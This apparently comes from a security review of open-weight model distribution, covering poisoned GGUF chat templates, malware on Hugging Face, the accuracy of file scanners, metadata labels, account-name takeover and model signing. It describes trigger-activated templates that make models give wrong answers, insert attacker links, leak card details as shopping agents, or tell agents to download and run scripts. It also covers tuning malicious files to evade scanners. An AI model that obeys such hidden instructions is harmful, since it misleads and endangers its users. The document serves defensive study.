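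The attacker in their study takes a legitimate GGUF model, changes only the template and uploads the result. The new template checks the user's latest message for a trigger phrase. If it finds one, it places a hidden instruction at the start of the model's input, ahead of any instructions from the company running the service. Otherwise it produces the same text as the original template. Without the trigger, the poisoned model therefore behaves identically to the clean one, so running more benchmarks would not expose it.

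Fogel and colleagues tried this on 18 models from seven families, with 500 factual questions for each combination of clean or poisoned template and trigger or no trigger. The hidden instruction asked for plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy was 89.6% with the clean template and 14.8% when the poisoned template met its trigger. The trigger alone, or the poisoned template alone, changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. A few of the models show how much the effect varied:

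| Model (billions of parameters) | Accuracy, clean template | Accuracy, poisoned template with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1) | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 96.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (70) | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3) | 90.4% | 17.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72) | 90.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 3 (4) | 90.0% | 67.6% |
| Qwen 3 (8) | 92.8% | 29.6% |
| Gemma 2 (2) | 89.8% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 2 (27) | 93.8% | 4.6% |

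Larger models followed the hidden instruction more reliably than smaller ones from the same family. The researchers suggest that models become easier to exploit as they get better at following instructions, though they did not establish causation. If they are right, this attack will become more effective as open-weight models improve, because the template puts its instruction in the channel that developers train models to give the highest priority.

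In a second test, the hidden instruction was to include a web address chosen by the attacker. With the trigger, models included the address 90% of the time when it was visible, 81% when it was hidden in the formatting and 67% when it was encoded. They never included it without the trigger.

The main results come from llama.cpp. The team repeated the tests on three of the models with three other programs for running models, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, and the attack's success rate differed by less than 5% on average. Three models is a small sample, but the result should generalise because all four programs run the template before the model receives any input.

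A hidden instruction can do more harm when the model is an agent that can use tools. Results varied widely between models across two sets of simulated tasks. On one set, the hidden instruction succeeded in 61% of triggered runs with an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model and 69% with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, but only 19% with Qwen 3, which often kept to the user's task or ran out of space while reasoning. In a separate demonstration, an agent shopping on a mock website sent the customer's invented card details to the researchers in all four triggered trials, then completed the purchase as normal.

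Defences against prompt injection, the practice of hiding instructions in the material a model reads, did little. They guard against suspicious text in web pages or messages, but the injected text here arrives with the system's own instructions. One defence reduced the Mistral model's rate on the second set of tasks from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed every ordinary task.

Fogel and colleagues also uploaded poisoned models to Hugging Face, where a completed scan raised no warning, and later removed them. When they reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face replied that it concerned how the site displays templates and was not a vulnerability. LM Studio said that users are responsible for the models they download. Few users could spot the attack, because it adds fewer than ten lines to a template that may have hundreds.

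Comparing a template with the developer's original takes little effort, and the researchers released a tool for it. This check works well for a company that wants an exact copy, but it would raise many false alarms across a whole hub because people often change templates for good reasons, such as fixing a fault or adding their own instructions. *BadTemplate* (2026), which describes a similar attack, proposes asking another language model to judge whether a template is malicious.

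### The Malspark scan

For some time there was no sign that anyone was using poisoned templates outside the laboratory. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* describes a search by the software company Splunk of 156,838 GGUF models listed on Hugging Face in January 2026. After removing duplicates, Hodgkinson had about 50 distinct templates worth examining, and none was malicious. The program downloaded only the first 20 megabytes or so of each file, which was enough to read the template but could not have revealed anything after the weights.

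On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, who runs the security project Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models. Of these repositories, 226,310 held GGUF files, with 2.56 petabytes of weights between them, according to Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) adds that the scan examined 572,184 templates without running them. The five malicious models amount to about one in every 45,000 GGUF repositories, but there may be more, because a scan can only find what its rules recognise.

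Two of the models carried a Windows program after the weights, in the part of the file that loaders ignore. The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and use the webcam. The uploader published the models on 22 and 24 November with clean templates, then replaced the templates on 26 November. The new templates instructed the model to begin every reply with a command. If the user copied and ran the command, it extracted the program from the model file and started it. The other three models, from a different account, targeted people who let an AI agent run commands. When a message contained a common phrase, the template inserted a false system instruction for the agent to download and run a script.

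The first attack shows why it matters that GGUF allows extra bytes. The template could not run a program, but it could be used to persuade a person to run the one already on their disk in those extra bytes. The safetensors loader would have rejected a file with the same addition.

All five repositories advertised "uncensored" models. Developers rarely publish such versions, so people who want one are convenient targets because they usually have to trust a stranger.

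Düzgün could establish what the files contained, when the templates changed and how often people had downloaded the models, which was 2,428 times by Hugging Face's counter on 27 November. He could not establish how many people that represented, or whether the attack had succeeded against any of them. His headline still refers to more than 2,400 victims. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) rightly questions this, since his own article explains that the number of downloads is not the number of people.

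The headline download count is a poor guide to harm. Loading any of the five models did nothing by itself; the victim or their agent had to run the suggested command. The two models with the Windows program accounted for 1,946 of the downloads, and everyone who downloaded them before 26 November got the program without the template that would trigger it. Düzgün could not recover the script from the other campaign, so its purpose is unknown.

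The figure is not an upper limit either. Faisal reports that the count had reached 2,807 by 28 November, before or around the time Hugging Face disabled the repositories. On 29 November, KIberblick found one of the files still available in Ollama's library, where it had been downloaded 173 times. Its hash matched that of the malicious original, so a hub could have found it automatically by comparing its files with Malspark's published list.

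### Labels in the metadata

Both formats have room for a licence or safety label. In safetensors, the free-text part of the header can hold any name-value pairs, but developers seldom use it for much. The GPT-2 example in Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* has a single entry, which identifies the file as coming from PyTorch.

GGUF's specification goes further and defines an optional entry for the licence. It has no standard entry for safety tests, but *All you need to know about GGUF* explains that anyone can add entries under their own prefix. Mintlify's *GGUF format* lists the entries that files commonly contain, including the model's architecture, its name and the amount of text it can handle at once. The list includes neither a licence entry nor a safety entry.

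A label inside the file would reach even people who download a single GGUF file and nothing else from the repository. It would stay with the weights when someone copied them to another machine or uploaded them elsewhere. A hub could also check for the label quickly and reject uploads without one, however large the model, because the metadata is at the start of the file. Hugging Face's documentation shows how to read a safetensors header over the internet without downloading the weights.

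Loaders are the weak point. The safetensors library only returns the free-text metadata to any program that requests it. GGUF programs act on the entries they need to run the model, and no common loader appears to reject a model because of its licence or because it lacks a safety test. A loader that did would reject most existing files, giving users a strong reason to switch to another program or an older version.

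Even if a loader enforced labels, a user could get around them. The GGUF project's own tools can copy a file while changing or removing any metadata entry, according to the manual published by Debian, a version of the Linux operating system. The weights and the model's behaviour stay the same. Converting a model to GGUF can also drop a label by accident, because the new file contains only the metadata that the conversion program writes.

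Safety instructions in a chat template are a more ambitious version of the same idea, because the template does affect what the model produces. Fogel and colleagues wrote templates that marked user messages as untrusted and told the model to stay within set limits. Together with a safety-minded system prompt, these templates raised the rate at which models refused malicious requests by an average of 12.5%, and no model refused a harmless question. Such a template can protect a service whose operator controls the software, but someone running the model at home can replace it using the llama.cpp option that ThreatRoundup recommends for avoiding poisoned templates.

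Labels are more promising where the user wants the check. A hospital could configure its servers to load only models labelled with an approved licence and a record of safety tests, and its staff would have little reason to remove the labels. Because any uploader can type in a favourable result, the hospital would still need a signature covering the whole file, including the template, to verify who wrote the labels. To enforce a check on an unwilling user, a format would have to keep the weights unreadable until the check succeeded, as encrypted formats try to do.

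## Scanning repositories for malicious files

Many people still load pickle files with restrictions off or run Python code from a repository, so restricted loading and data-only formats don't protect them. A hub can help by scanning for malware before they download anything. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that Hugging Face was the only major hub with built-in scanners. Kaggle relied on its community and on running code in isolated notebooks, and PyTorch's hub left safety entirely to the user.

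### What Hugging Face checks

Five scanners now contribute to Hugging Face's scan of each commit:

| Scanner | Who runs or supplies it | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | Open-source antivirus program, developed by Cisco | Known malware of all kinds and, more recently, dangerous pickle files |
| PickleScan | Open-source tool, run by Hugging Face | Suspicious functions that a pickle file imports |
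| Guardian | Protect AI, a partner since October 2024 | Attacks hidden in pickle, Keras and other model formats |
| JFrog's scanner | JFrog, a partner since 2025 | Code inside model files, and whether it would do harm |
| VirusTotal | Google's file-checking service, a partner since October 2025 | Anything that its collection of antivirus programs recognises |

The list of scanners grew because the early ones covered little. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that ClamAV does not catch attacks in pickle files, so the hub added a separate scan that shows the functions each pickle file imports and highlights the suspicious ones. Cisco has since extended ClamAV to detect loading risks in the most common pickle formats. Partners also widened coverage. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports more than 4 million models scanned, though this probably counts each version of a model separately.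 VirusTotal's results appear on the file's page, with a link to a public report (VirusTotal, 2025).

JFrog's scanner was meant to raise fewer false alarms. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains that code inside model weights is not always malicious, so the scanner analyses what the code would do before raising an alarm. JFrog says this removes 96% of the false alarms that other scanners raise on the hub, but that figure comes from its own announcement of the partnership.

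A user sees each scanner's result and an overall label beside the file. The results often conflict. For the 2025 study, researchers uploaded 11 test files with Hugging Face's permission. Six were attacks on flaws that they had found in Keras and Skops, two tools for saving models, and had made public several weeks earlier. The other five were for comparison, and most were harmless. Three of the attacks were labelled "unsafe" and two "safe", while the sixth stayed in a queue and never got a label. Protect AI and JFrog each passed an attack that the other flagged. Two harmless files were also labelled "unsafe" because they contained a small custom function that did nothing.

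ClamAV found no issue in any of the 11 files, and PickleScan classified them all as non-pickle files. One was actually a malicious pickle file whose name did not suggest its format. PickleScan flagged it when the researchers uploaded it under other names.

Some files have no scan result. Hugging Face explains that a missing badge can mean that a scan is running, is waiting to run or has failed, and the user can't tell which. Qin and colleagues surveyed popular repositories and found 9,544 pickle files, of which 685, about one in 14, had no valid result from the hub's pickle scan. They inspected all 685 and found nothing malicious, but an attacker would want a malicious file to be among those without a valid result.

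### A warning, not a block

Hugging Face's documentation warns users about an unsafe file and advises the repository's owner to remove it, but does not mention stopping downloads. On the company's forum, Harsh12 asked in *About unsafe file on hugging face* whether an unsafe mark on a recommendation model could lead to losing the account. The reply was that the mark is just a warning to users and the owner.

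The clearest evidence that files can stay available after scanners flag them comes from Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*. Their scanner, ModelShield, found 41 malicious models among 105,000 uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026. At the time, Hugging Face's own scanners had flagged six of the 41 and some of the files in a seventh. All seven were still available in September.

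Most of the 41 seem to have been tests by security researchers, since many had names indicating that they were meant to get past a scanner. Ali and Case classed two as real malware. One gave an attacker remote control of the victim's machine. It had been online for three days without a warning and had 108 downloads. Hugging Face removed it within two days of their report. The other collected details about the machine and sent them elsewhere. Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it, but it was one of the seven still available in September.

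The company can disable a repository, as it did with the 13 in JFrog's ARTEX case, but this takes a separate decision because a scan result alone does not trigger it.

Programs that download models without opening the hub's web pages can still get the scan results. In the forum thread *Is there any way to get model scan results*, a command-line user asked how to check for a bad result before downloading. The answer was to request a more detailed file list from the hub and specify that it include scan results. A careful company could build this into its download process, but people who download in the ordinary way don't get the results.

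A scan for malicious files could also check whether a repository states a licence or includes an evaluation record, because those questions have exact answers. Scanners have much more difficulty determining whether an unfamiliar file is malicious.

### Lists of forbidden and approved functions

Most scanners check the functions that a pickle file imports against a list. A denylist contains functions known to be dangerous, such as the one that passes a command to the operating system, and the scanner flags any file that imports one of them. Legitimate models seldom need these functions, so false alarms should be rare. But Python and its add-on libraries contain an enormous number of functions, and an attacker can evade the scanner by using a harmful one that is missing from the list.

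A scanner with an allowlist flags any function not on the list. This catches previously unknown attacks, but it also flags harmless models. PyTorch's weights-only mode has the same problem. A hybrid scanner uses both an allowlist and a denylist, and puts functions on neither list in a middle category.

Qin and colleagues classify Protect AI's ModelScan as a denylist scanner, Trail of Bits' Fickling as an allowlist scanner, and PickleScan as a hybrid. PickleScan's middle category probably explains the "caution" label on Hugging Face. Of the 8,859 pickle files in the survey that had a result, 2,998 were labeled "caution", 5,840 "safe", and 21 "unsafe".

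The team inspected the 21 files labeled unsafe and found them all harmless. Most were versions of YOLO, the image-recognition models that also caused trouble for restricted loaders. These models use `getattr`, a basic Python function that fetches a named part of an object. A legitimate model might use it to find one of its own layers, while an attacker might use it to reach something dangerous. ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling flagged all 21 files because they check names against a list, which cannot distinguish the two uses.

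### Three tests of the scanners

Three teams published comparisons in 2026. Ali and Case used the 84 malicious and 252 benign files from the PickleBall study. Qin and colleagues built PickleBench, which has 92 malicious and 959 benign models. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues ran a benchmark at the online marketplace eBay with 170 synthetic files, grouped into 145 families so that copies of one file under different names would count once. Seventy families were malicious, 65 were benign, and ten were damaged files with no right answer.

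Each cell below gives the share of malicious files the scanner missed, then the share of benign files it wrongly flagged. The PickleBench and eBay benchmark rates exclude files on which the scanner reached no verdict.

| Scanner | PickleBall files (Ali and Case) | PickleBench (Qin and colleagues) | eBay benchmark (Lan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 10.7% / 6.3% | 8.4% / 4.9% | 0% / 0% |
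| PickleScan | 6.0% / 6.3% | 0% / 28.7% | Not tested |
| ModelAudit | 2.4% / 36.1% | Not tested | 0% / 92.3% |
| Fickling | 97.6% / 100% | 1.2% / 99.5% | 0% / 100% |
| DITTO | Not tested | 0% / 0.7% | Not tested |
| ModelShield | 44.0% / 0% | Not tested | Not tested |

ModelScan's perfect score in the eBay benchmark is misleading because it covers only the families for which ModelScan gave a verdict. These were 67 of the 135 families with a known answer (49.6%), and the scanner failed to finish on 48 of the 70 malicious families. It did better in PickleBench but still completed only 79.3% of the files. A hub that relied on ModelScan alone would have to either hold back files that get no verdict, which would inconvenience many honest uploaders, or let them through, which would let attackers evade the check by making the scanner fail.

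ModelAudit, another open-source scanner, had the opposite problem. It gave a verdict on every family and caught all 70 malicious ones, but it also flagged 60 of the 65 benign ones. An alarm therefore barely raised the probability that a family in this benchmark was malicious, from 52% (70 of 135) to 54% (70 of 130). Its clean verdicts were more useful, since all five were correct.

Lan and colleagues also tried flagging a file if any of the three scanners flagged it, which gave the same results as ModelAudit alone. ModelAudit and Fickling flagged all 48 malicious families that ModelScan had failed to scan, but this is expected of scanners that flag nearly everything. Combining scanners helps only if they make different mistakes, as Protect AI's and JFrog's did in the 2025 study.

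Some of the disagreement is about what scanners are for. Lan and colleagues counted a warning as false if they had built the file to be harmless, even when it contained something a cautious company might ban. ModelAudit's and Fickling's false alarms were all of this kind. A bank that wants no custom code in its models could reasonably treat those warnings as correct, but they are little help to someone checking whether a file will steal their passwords.

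Fickling's results depended heavily on who ran the test. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) reports that the scanner caught every malicious file and cleared 99% of the safe ones. All three independent teams found that it flagged practically every benign file it could judge. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the default allowlist, which permits only a few basic Python functions, when almost every real model needs others. Trail of Bits tested a longer list that its staff had written for AI models, which probably explains the difference. The company also made its malicious files by inserting harmful code into clean ones, and these may be easier to detect than attacks designed to evade scanners. Anyone who uses Fickling's default settings should expect results like those of the independent teams.

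A 2024 study by Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli found that Hugging Face had flagged 38% of files in unsafe formats. Such formats can carry malicious code, but nearly all of these files were presumably harmless, so the other 62% were not missed attacks. The study predates most current scanners and is now mainly of historical interest.

### Judging a file by what it does

Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, tries to determine how a model uses a suspicious function. It has the model's own library open the file and find the pickle instructions, then takes over before any of them run. It follows the instructions one at a time, building ordinary objects as Python would. When it reaches a step that would import, call or alter something sensitive, it records the step without performing it.

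The full record averages 2,995 steps, most of them routine. DITTO works backwards from the sensitive steps and keeps only the steps that led to them, which reduces the average to 404. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash by default, then uses the remaining steps to judge whether the file is rebuilding a model or doing something else. For a YOLO file, it can recognize that `getattr` only fetches a part of the model.

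On PickleBench, DITTO caught all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged an average of seven of the 959 benign ones over three runs. The comparison with other scanners somewhat favours DITTO. Qin and colleagues contributed 715 of the files, made up of 21 benign models that Hugging Face had wrongly labelled unsafe, nine attacks built to defeat scanners, and 685 files without a valid scan result from the hub. They also used these files to identify the weaknesses that DITTO was designed to fix. An independent sample would be a fairer test.

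The language model also makes the result less predictable. In seven of the 20 false alarms over the three runs, its explanation described a harmless file but its verdict was "likely malicious". When GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, replaced DeepSeek, DITTO missed 24 malicious files, many of which only demonstrated an attack by printing a message. DITTO made no mistakes with Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. An attacker could also put text in a file to persuade the language model that the file is harmless. DITTO resisted one such attempt, but the researchers accept that a more sophisticated one might work.

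ModelShield loads each file in an isolated process, runs the model on a made-up input and records the process's requests to the operating system. It then separates the model's requests from those of the surrounding software and checks the model's requests against 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. It flagged none of the 252 benign PickleBall files.

ModelShield missed 37 of the 84 malicious files, though most of these misses were not serious. In 23 cases, the code ran but did something harmless, such as printing a message. Four files were broken, and one contained no attack. The other nine needed Windows or software that was missing from the test machine, and ModelShield caught five of them after the researchers installed the software. These nine misses point to the method's main weakness, which is that a scanner that watches a model run can detect only what happens during the test. It will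 miss an attack that waits for a certain date or a particular input.

DITTO and ModelShield may both be fast enough to scan a large hub. DITTO took about 4 seconds per model, compared with a quarter of a second or less for the three older scanners on the same machine. ModelShield took a median of 12 seconds, and Ali and Case estimate that one copy could process 4,856 models a day. Hugging Face grew by about a million models in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly 3,700 a day. A few machines could probably handle new models of modest size, although the hub scans every commit and ModelShield was tested only on files of up to 5 gigabytes.

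### When the scanner and the loader read a file differently

A scanner that never runs a file has to predict how a loader will read it, and it can miss malicious code when that prediction is wrong. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code but had no warning. It called the technique nullifAI. The pickle instructions in both files were damaged partway through. Python's loader ran the malicious instructions before it reached the damage and stopped with an error. The scanner PickleScan needed an intact file to complete its check, and it did not report the danger.

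Hugging Face removed the models within a day of hearing from ReversingLabs and changed PickleScan to detect threats in damaged pickle files. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a trial of the technique than an active campaign. The fix dealt with this mismatch, but AI libraries open model files in many ways, and a scanner that imitates them has to reproduce each one correctly. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) found that existing scanners missed most of the loading routes they tested.

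Ali and Case tested 29 published ways of avoiding detection, including some from that study. ModelScan, PickleScan, Fickling and ModelAudit each missed several, and ModelShield caught all of them. This is roughly as expected, because the techniques change how harmful code gets onto the machine, while ModelShield checks what the code does there. DITTO avoids many of the same mismatches by opening the file with the library's own loader.

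Attackers can also test malicious files against scanners before uploading them. ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling are free to download, so an attacker can adjust a file until none of them flags it. Hugging Face's partners run scanners that are harder to obtain, but the hub displays their results, so an attacker can read them within minutes and try again. Tests on old malware therefore overstate how well scanners will work against someone trying to evade them. Scanners remain useful against careless attackers and reused files.

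### Why most alarms are false

Malicious models are rare, which matters as much as a scanner's accuracy. When nearly all files are harmless, even a low false-alarm rate (the share of harmless files that a scanner flags) can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

The 9,544 pickle files in Qin and colleagues' survey give a sense of the scale. In the team's first test, PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of 706 benign models, or 25.1%. DITTO's rate on PickleBench was 0.7%. If these rates applied to the whole survey and almost every file in it was harmless, the numbers of false alarms would be:

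- PickleScan: 9,544 × 25.1% ≈ 2,400
- DITTO: 9,544 × 0.7% ≈ 67

If ten of the files were malicious and both scanners caught them all, about one in 240 PickleScan alarms would be real, compared with one in eight for DITTO.

This is only an illustration, because the 706 models were not a typical sample. Hugging Face had wrongly labelled 21 of them unsafe and had no valid result for the rest. PickleScan's rate on the PickleBall files was much lower, at 6.3%. On the hub, only 21 of the survey's files were labelled "unsafe", but nearly 3,000 were labelled "caution". The hub's rate is close to the PickleScan figure if users treat "caution" as a warning, but far below it if they look only for "unsafe".

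Ali and Case ran ModelScan, PickleScan, Fickling and ModelAudit on 10,000 real uploaded models. Together the four scanners flagged 565 models, and a manual check found that eight of these, or one in 71, were malicious. At Hugging Face's rate of growth, the same mix of scanners would flag about 200 new models a day, three of them malicious. ModelShield caught five of the eight. Two of the others crashed before their code could run, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it.

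Attacks by criminals, as opposed to researchers' tests, are rarer still. Ali and Case kept ModelShield running on Hugging Face until 19 August 2026 and scanned another 224,164 models. They found 105 more malicious ones and again classed two as real malware, for a total of four in about 330,000 models over both periods. Düzgün found five malicious GGUF models among 3.27 million repositories in November. Ali and Case found no malicious models among 30,000 on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle, though they would have expected about 16 at Hugging Face's rate. Attackers and researchers both seem to concentrate on the largest hub.

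Warnings are easy to ignore when so few of them are real. A developer who investigates 20 alarms and finds 20 harmless models will reasonably conclude that the next one is harmless too, and will usually be right. Reviewers at a hub face the same temptation. The problem is hard to fix by adding scanners, because combining their alarms usually adds false ones faster than real ones.

### Whether developers act on warnings

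The available evidence suggests that many users ignore scanners' warnings or never see them. In Qin and colleagues' survey, the most popular model with an "unsafe" file was BoltzGen, a protein-design model with about 600,000 downloads a month. A model from Nvidia with a "caution" label had 1.5 million. Some of those downloads came from automated systems that cannot read a web page. Both models were harmless, so the people who ignored the labels were right to do so, but they also learned to put little trust in the labels.

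False positives also affect publishers. In the forum thread *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, the owner of a model that rates the severity of software vulnerabilities reported that Hugging Face had marked it as unsafe. The owner was fairly sure this was a mistake and asked how to get it corrected. Another user, unsure of the procedure, pointed to a documentation page that gives an email address. If correcting a wrong label is slow or unclear, honest publishers have a reason to tell their users to disregard the label.

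Download counts can't show how many people saw a warning and turned back. Hugging Face could find out by comparing downloads before and after a label appears, and by counting browser downloads separately from downloads by programs. A warning that takes even a few minutes to appear will come too late for some users. One of the malicious models that Ali and Case found in the summer had 126 downloads when they detected it, less than an hour after upload, though most were probably automated.

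As a stronger measure, Hugging Face's own download tools could refuse files labelled "unsafe" unless the user overrides the refusal, much as Transformers already refuses to run repository code. In the survey by Qin and colleagues, this would have stopped 21 of the 8,859 pickle files with a result, all of them harmless. Among Ali and Case's 41 malicious models, it would have stopped at most seven. The refusal would therefore cause honest users little inconvenience but also provide little protection. Extending it to files labelled "caution" would affect a third of the pickle files in the survey, and many people would soon learn to override it without thinking.

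A company that downloads only a few models can investigate every scanner alarm by hand. If it downloaded 50 new models a year and ran the same four scanners as Ali and Case, it would get about three alarms a year at the rate those scanners flagged models on the hub. Hugging Face would have to investigate about 200 a day.

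## Proving who published a model: account names, signatures and provenance records

People usually choose a model by its name, its publisher and how many others seem to use it, all of which an attacker can fake on a hub. A digital signature lets users check the publisher without relying on the model's page, as long as they know whose signature to expect.

### Names and download counts

Programs fetch a model from Hugging Face by its address, which consists of an account name and a model name. In 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that someone else can take over an address after its owner deletes the account, because Hugging Face lets anyone else register the account name. The new owner can recreate a model under its old address, and every program that still uses the address will download the new files.

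Users can usually tell when an account has been deleted, because downloads fail until someone takes the name. A takeover is harder to notice after a transfer. If a company moves its models to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old address, so users don't have to change their code. If the company then deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, any model the stranger uploads to the old address takes precedence over the redirect, and users see no interruption.

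Unit 42 researchers showed that an attacker could re-register a deleted Hugging Face account name and use it to run code on two cloud services that offer Hugging Face models. Google's Vertex AI listed several models as verified for deployment even though their original accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered one of those account names, uploaded a model containing code that gave them remote access, and deployed it through Vertex AI, gaining control of the isolated environment that ran the model. The same test on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry gave them initial access to the customer's cloud account, with the permissions of the service running the model. They also found model addresses that could be taken over in the same way in thousands of open-source projects and in Kaggle's catalogue, so the problem can affect people who have never visited Hugging Face.

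Google now scans daily for models whose accounts have disappeared and blocks their deployment. Unit 42 also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but warned that anyone who fetches models by name alone was still at risk. Users can protect themselves by requesting the original model's commit hash. An impostor's repository would have no commit with that hash unless its contents were identical, so the download would fail. This works only if they recorded the hash while the original model was still available.

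Impostors can also imitate an active publisher. CSO Online's *Malicious Hugging Face model masquerading as OpenAI release hits 244K downloads* (2026) describes a repository that posed as OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a genuine release. The uploader had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word and added a Python file that downloaded and ran a program for stealing passwords from Windows computers. The repository had about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes before it was removed. HiddenLayer, the AI security firm that investigated, thought these counts were probably inflated, which would have helped the repository look genuine.

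A third case began in September 2026. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven Hugging Face accounts, with more than 32,000 downloads. The attacker presented them as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2, hoping to reach people who run models on GPU servers. The most popular one had 28,412 downloads by 28 October and contained no model. If the user trusted its Python code, the repository installed a hidden cryptocurrency miner. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access.

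Hugging Face's scanners missed the threat. According to Antipov, this was because Protect AI's and JFrog's tools looked for known malware and dangerous file formats and did not detect what the Python code would do. Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the first group of accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. By the time Antipov's article came out, Hugging Face had blocked the main repository, but a copy was still available under another account.

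The download count is again a poor measure of harm. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. It also saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed. Both figures suggest far fewer than 32,000 victims, though neither measures what the attacker could have done with remote access.

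### Signing a folder of files

A signature could have told careful users that these files did not come from OpenAI or Alibaba, had those companies signed their releases. In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe a standard way of doing this. They developed it with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The standard covers a whole folder with one signature:

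1. The publisher's program computes a hash of every file, including the settings and the tokenizer.
2. It writes the hashes into a list, called a manifest.
3. It signs the list with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher should have.
4. The publisher uploads the list and the signature in a separate file, leaving the model's own files unchanged.
5. After downloading the model, the user's program checks the signature with the matching public key, then recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list.

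Suppose a repository contains weights, a settings file and a chat template. The publisher's signed list gives the template's hash as 95be (shortened here). Someone then changes one byte of the template in a copy of the repository. The user's program computes a different hash, perhaps 03d8, and the check fails. The attacker could write 03d8 into the list, but the publisher's signature would no longer match, and making a new signature requires the publisher's private key.

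The outcome changes if the publisher signed only the weights and the settings:

| What happens to the copy | All three files signed | Template left out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Passes | Passes |
| One byte of the weights changes | Fails | Fails |
| One byte of the template changes | Fails | Passes |
| Someone quantizes the weights | New file has no signature | New file has no signature |

The altered template passes in the last column because the program has no hash to compare it with. For the same reason, a checking program should reject files that are not on the list. Otherwise, an attacker could add a Python file to the folder unnoticed. A quantized file has a different hash from the original, so it needs its own signature from whoever made it. The original signature still matches the original weights.

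Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, examined what happens when a signature leaves files out. They left the model alone and altered its wrapper, the templates and scripts that prepare the input and process the output, together with a settings file that the wrapper reads. The changes were harmless, such as adding a banner to the model's answers. They measured how often the change showed up in the final output, first with no defence and then with a signature that did not cover the wrapper or the settings:

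| Model | No defence | Partial signature |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 98% | 75% |
| Mistral 7B | 91% | 76% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 92% | 79% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B (text and images) | 100% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94% | 82% |

Partial signing gave no real protection against this attack, because a signature that omits the altered files cannot detect changes to them. Arif and colleagues attribute the drop below 100% to how software displays, parses and filters the output, and report that the hidden condition in the wrapper worked every time. Signing the whole folder would block the attack, because the altered files would fail the check. The researchers treat this as a consequence of the design, so it does not depend on the figures in the table.

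Templates and scripts are much easier to tamper with than weights, but publishers may sign only the weights because training them is expensive. GGUF helps protect templates because a hash of the model file also covers the template inside it.

### Long-lived keys and short-lived certificates

A successful signature check shows that the holder of a certain key signed the files. The user still has to connect that key with a publisher, and OpenSSF's standard does not prescribe how. Publishers can use a bare key, a certificate from their own company's system, or Sigstore, an open-source signing service.

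The simplest arrangement is to sign models with one long-lived key. *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains how Nvidia does this for the models in its own catalogue. Users download a public certificate once and can then check any of the company's models, even offline. Nvidia has to keep the private key secret for as long as it is in use, because a thief could sign malicious models in the company's name until users learned to reject the key. Users get both the certificate and the models from Nvidia's servers, so an attacker who controlled those servers could replace both, though someone who had saved the certificate earlier would notice the change.

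Sigstore replaces the long-lived key with a login. The publisher, or the automated system that trained the model, proves its identity through an existing account. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties a fresh key to that identity and stays valid only long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log, and the publisher uploads the certificate with proof of the log entry. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, users can still check the model after the certificate expires because the log shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid.

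Because the publisher keeps no long-term key, a thief can't steal one later. The weak point is instead the publisher's account, since anyone who takes it over can obtain a genuine certificate. If a rogue insider releases a model in a company's name, the log makes the release visible, but the company will find out only if someone there watches for unexpected entries. The claim in Sigstore that the log should stop such releases is therefore too strong.

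The user also has to specify which identity to accept, because an attacker can log in to Sigstore with an ordinary account and sign a counterfeit Qwen2 model, and the signature will be valid for the attacker's identity. To catch this, the user must know which account or system Alibaba signs with. Alibaba would need to publish that somewhere an impostor cannot edit, such as its own website, because anyone can copy a model card.

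### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key or identity signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. It does not prove that the files are safe. The attacker in the Qwen2 case could have signed all 31 repositories, and every signature check would have passed for users who accepted any signer.

A signature also does not show that a model is safe. Düzgün found malicious GGUF models whose uploader had replaced clean chat templates with poisoned ones. A signature on the first version would not have matched the second, but the uploader could have signed the new version too. An honest publisher might also sign a model without knowing that someone had poisoned its training data. McCann's *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) cites the 2024 backdoor in xz-utils, a widely used compression tool. Signatures did not prevent that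 attack because the attacker had gained a trusted position.

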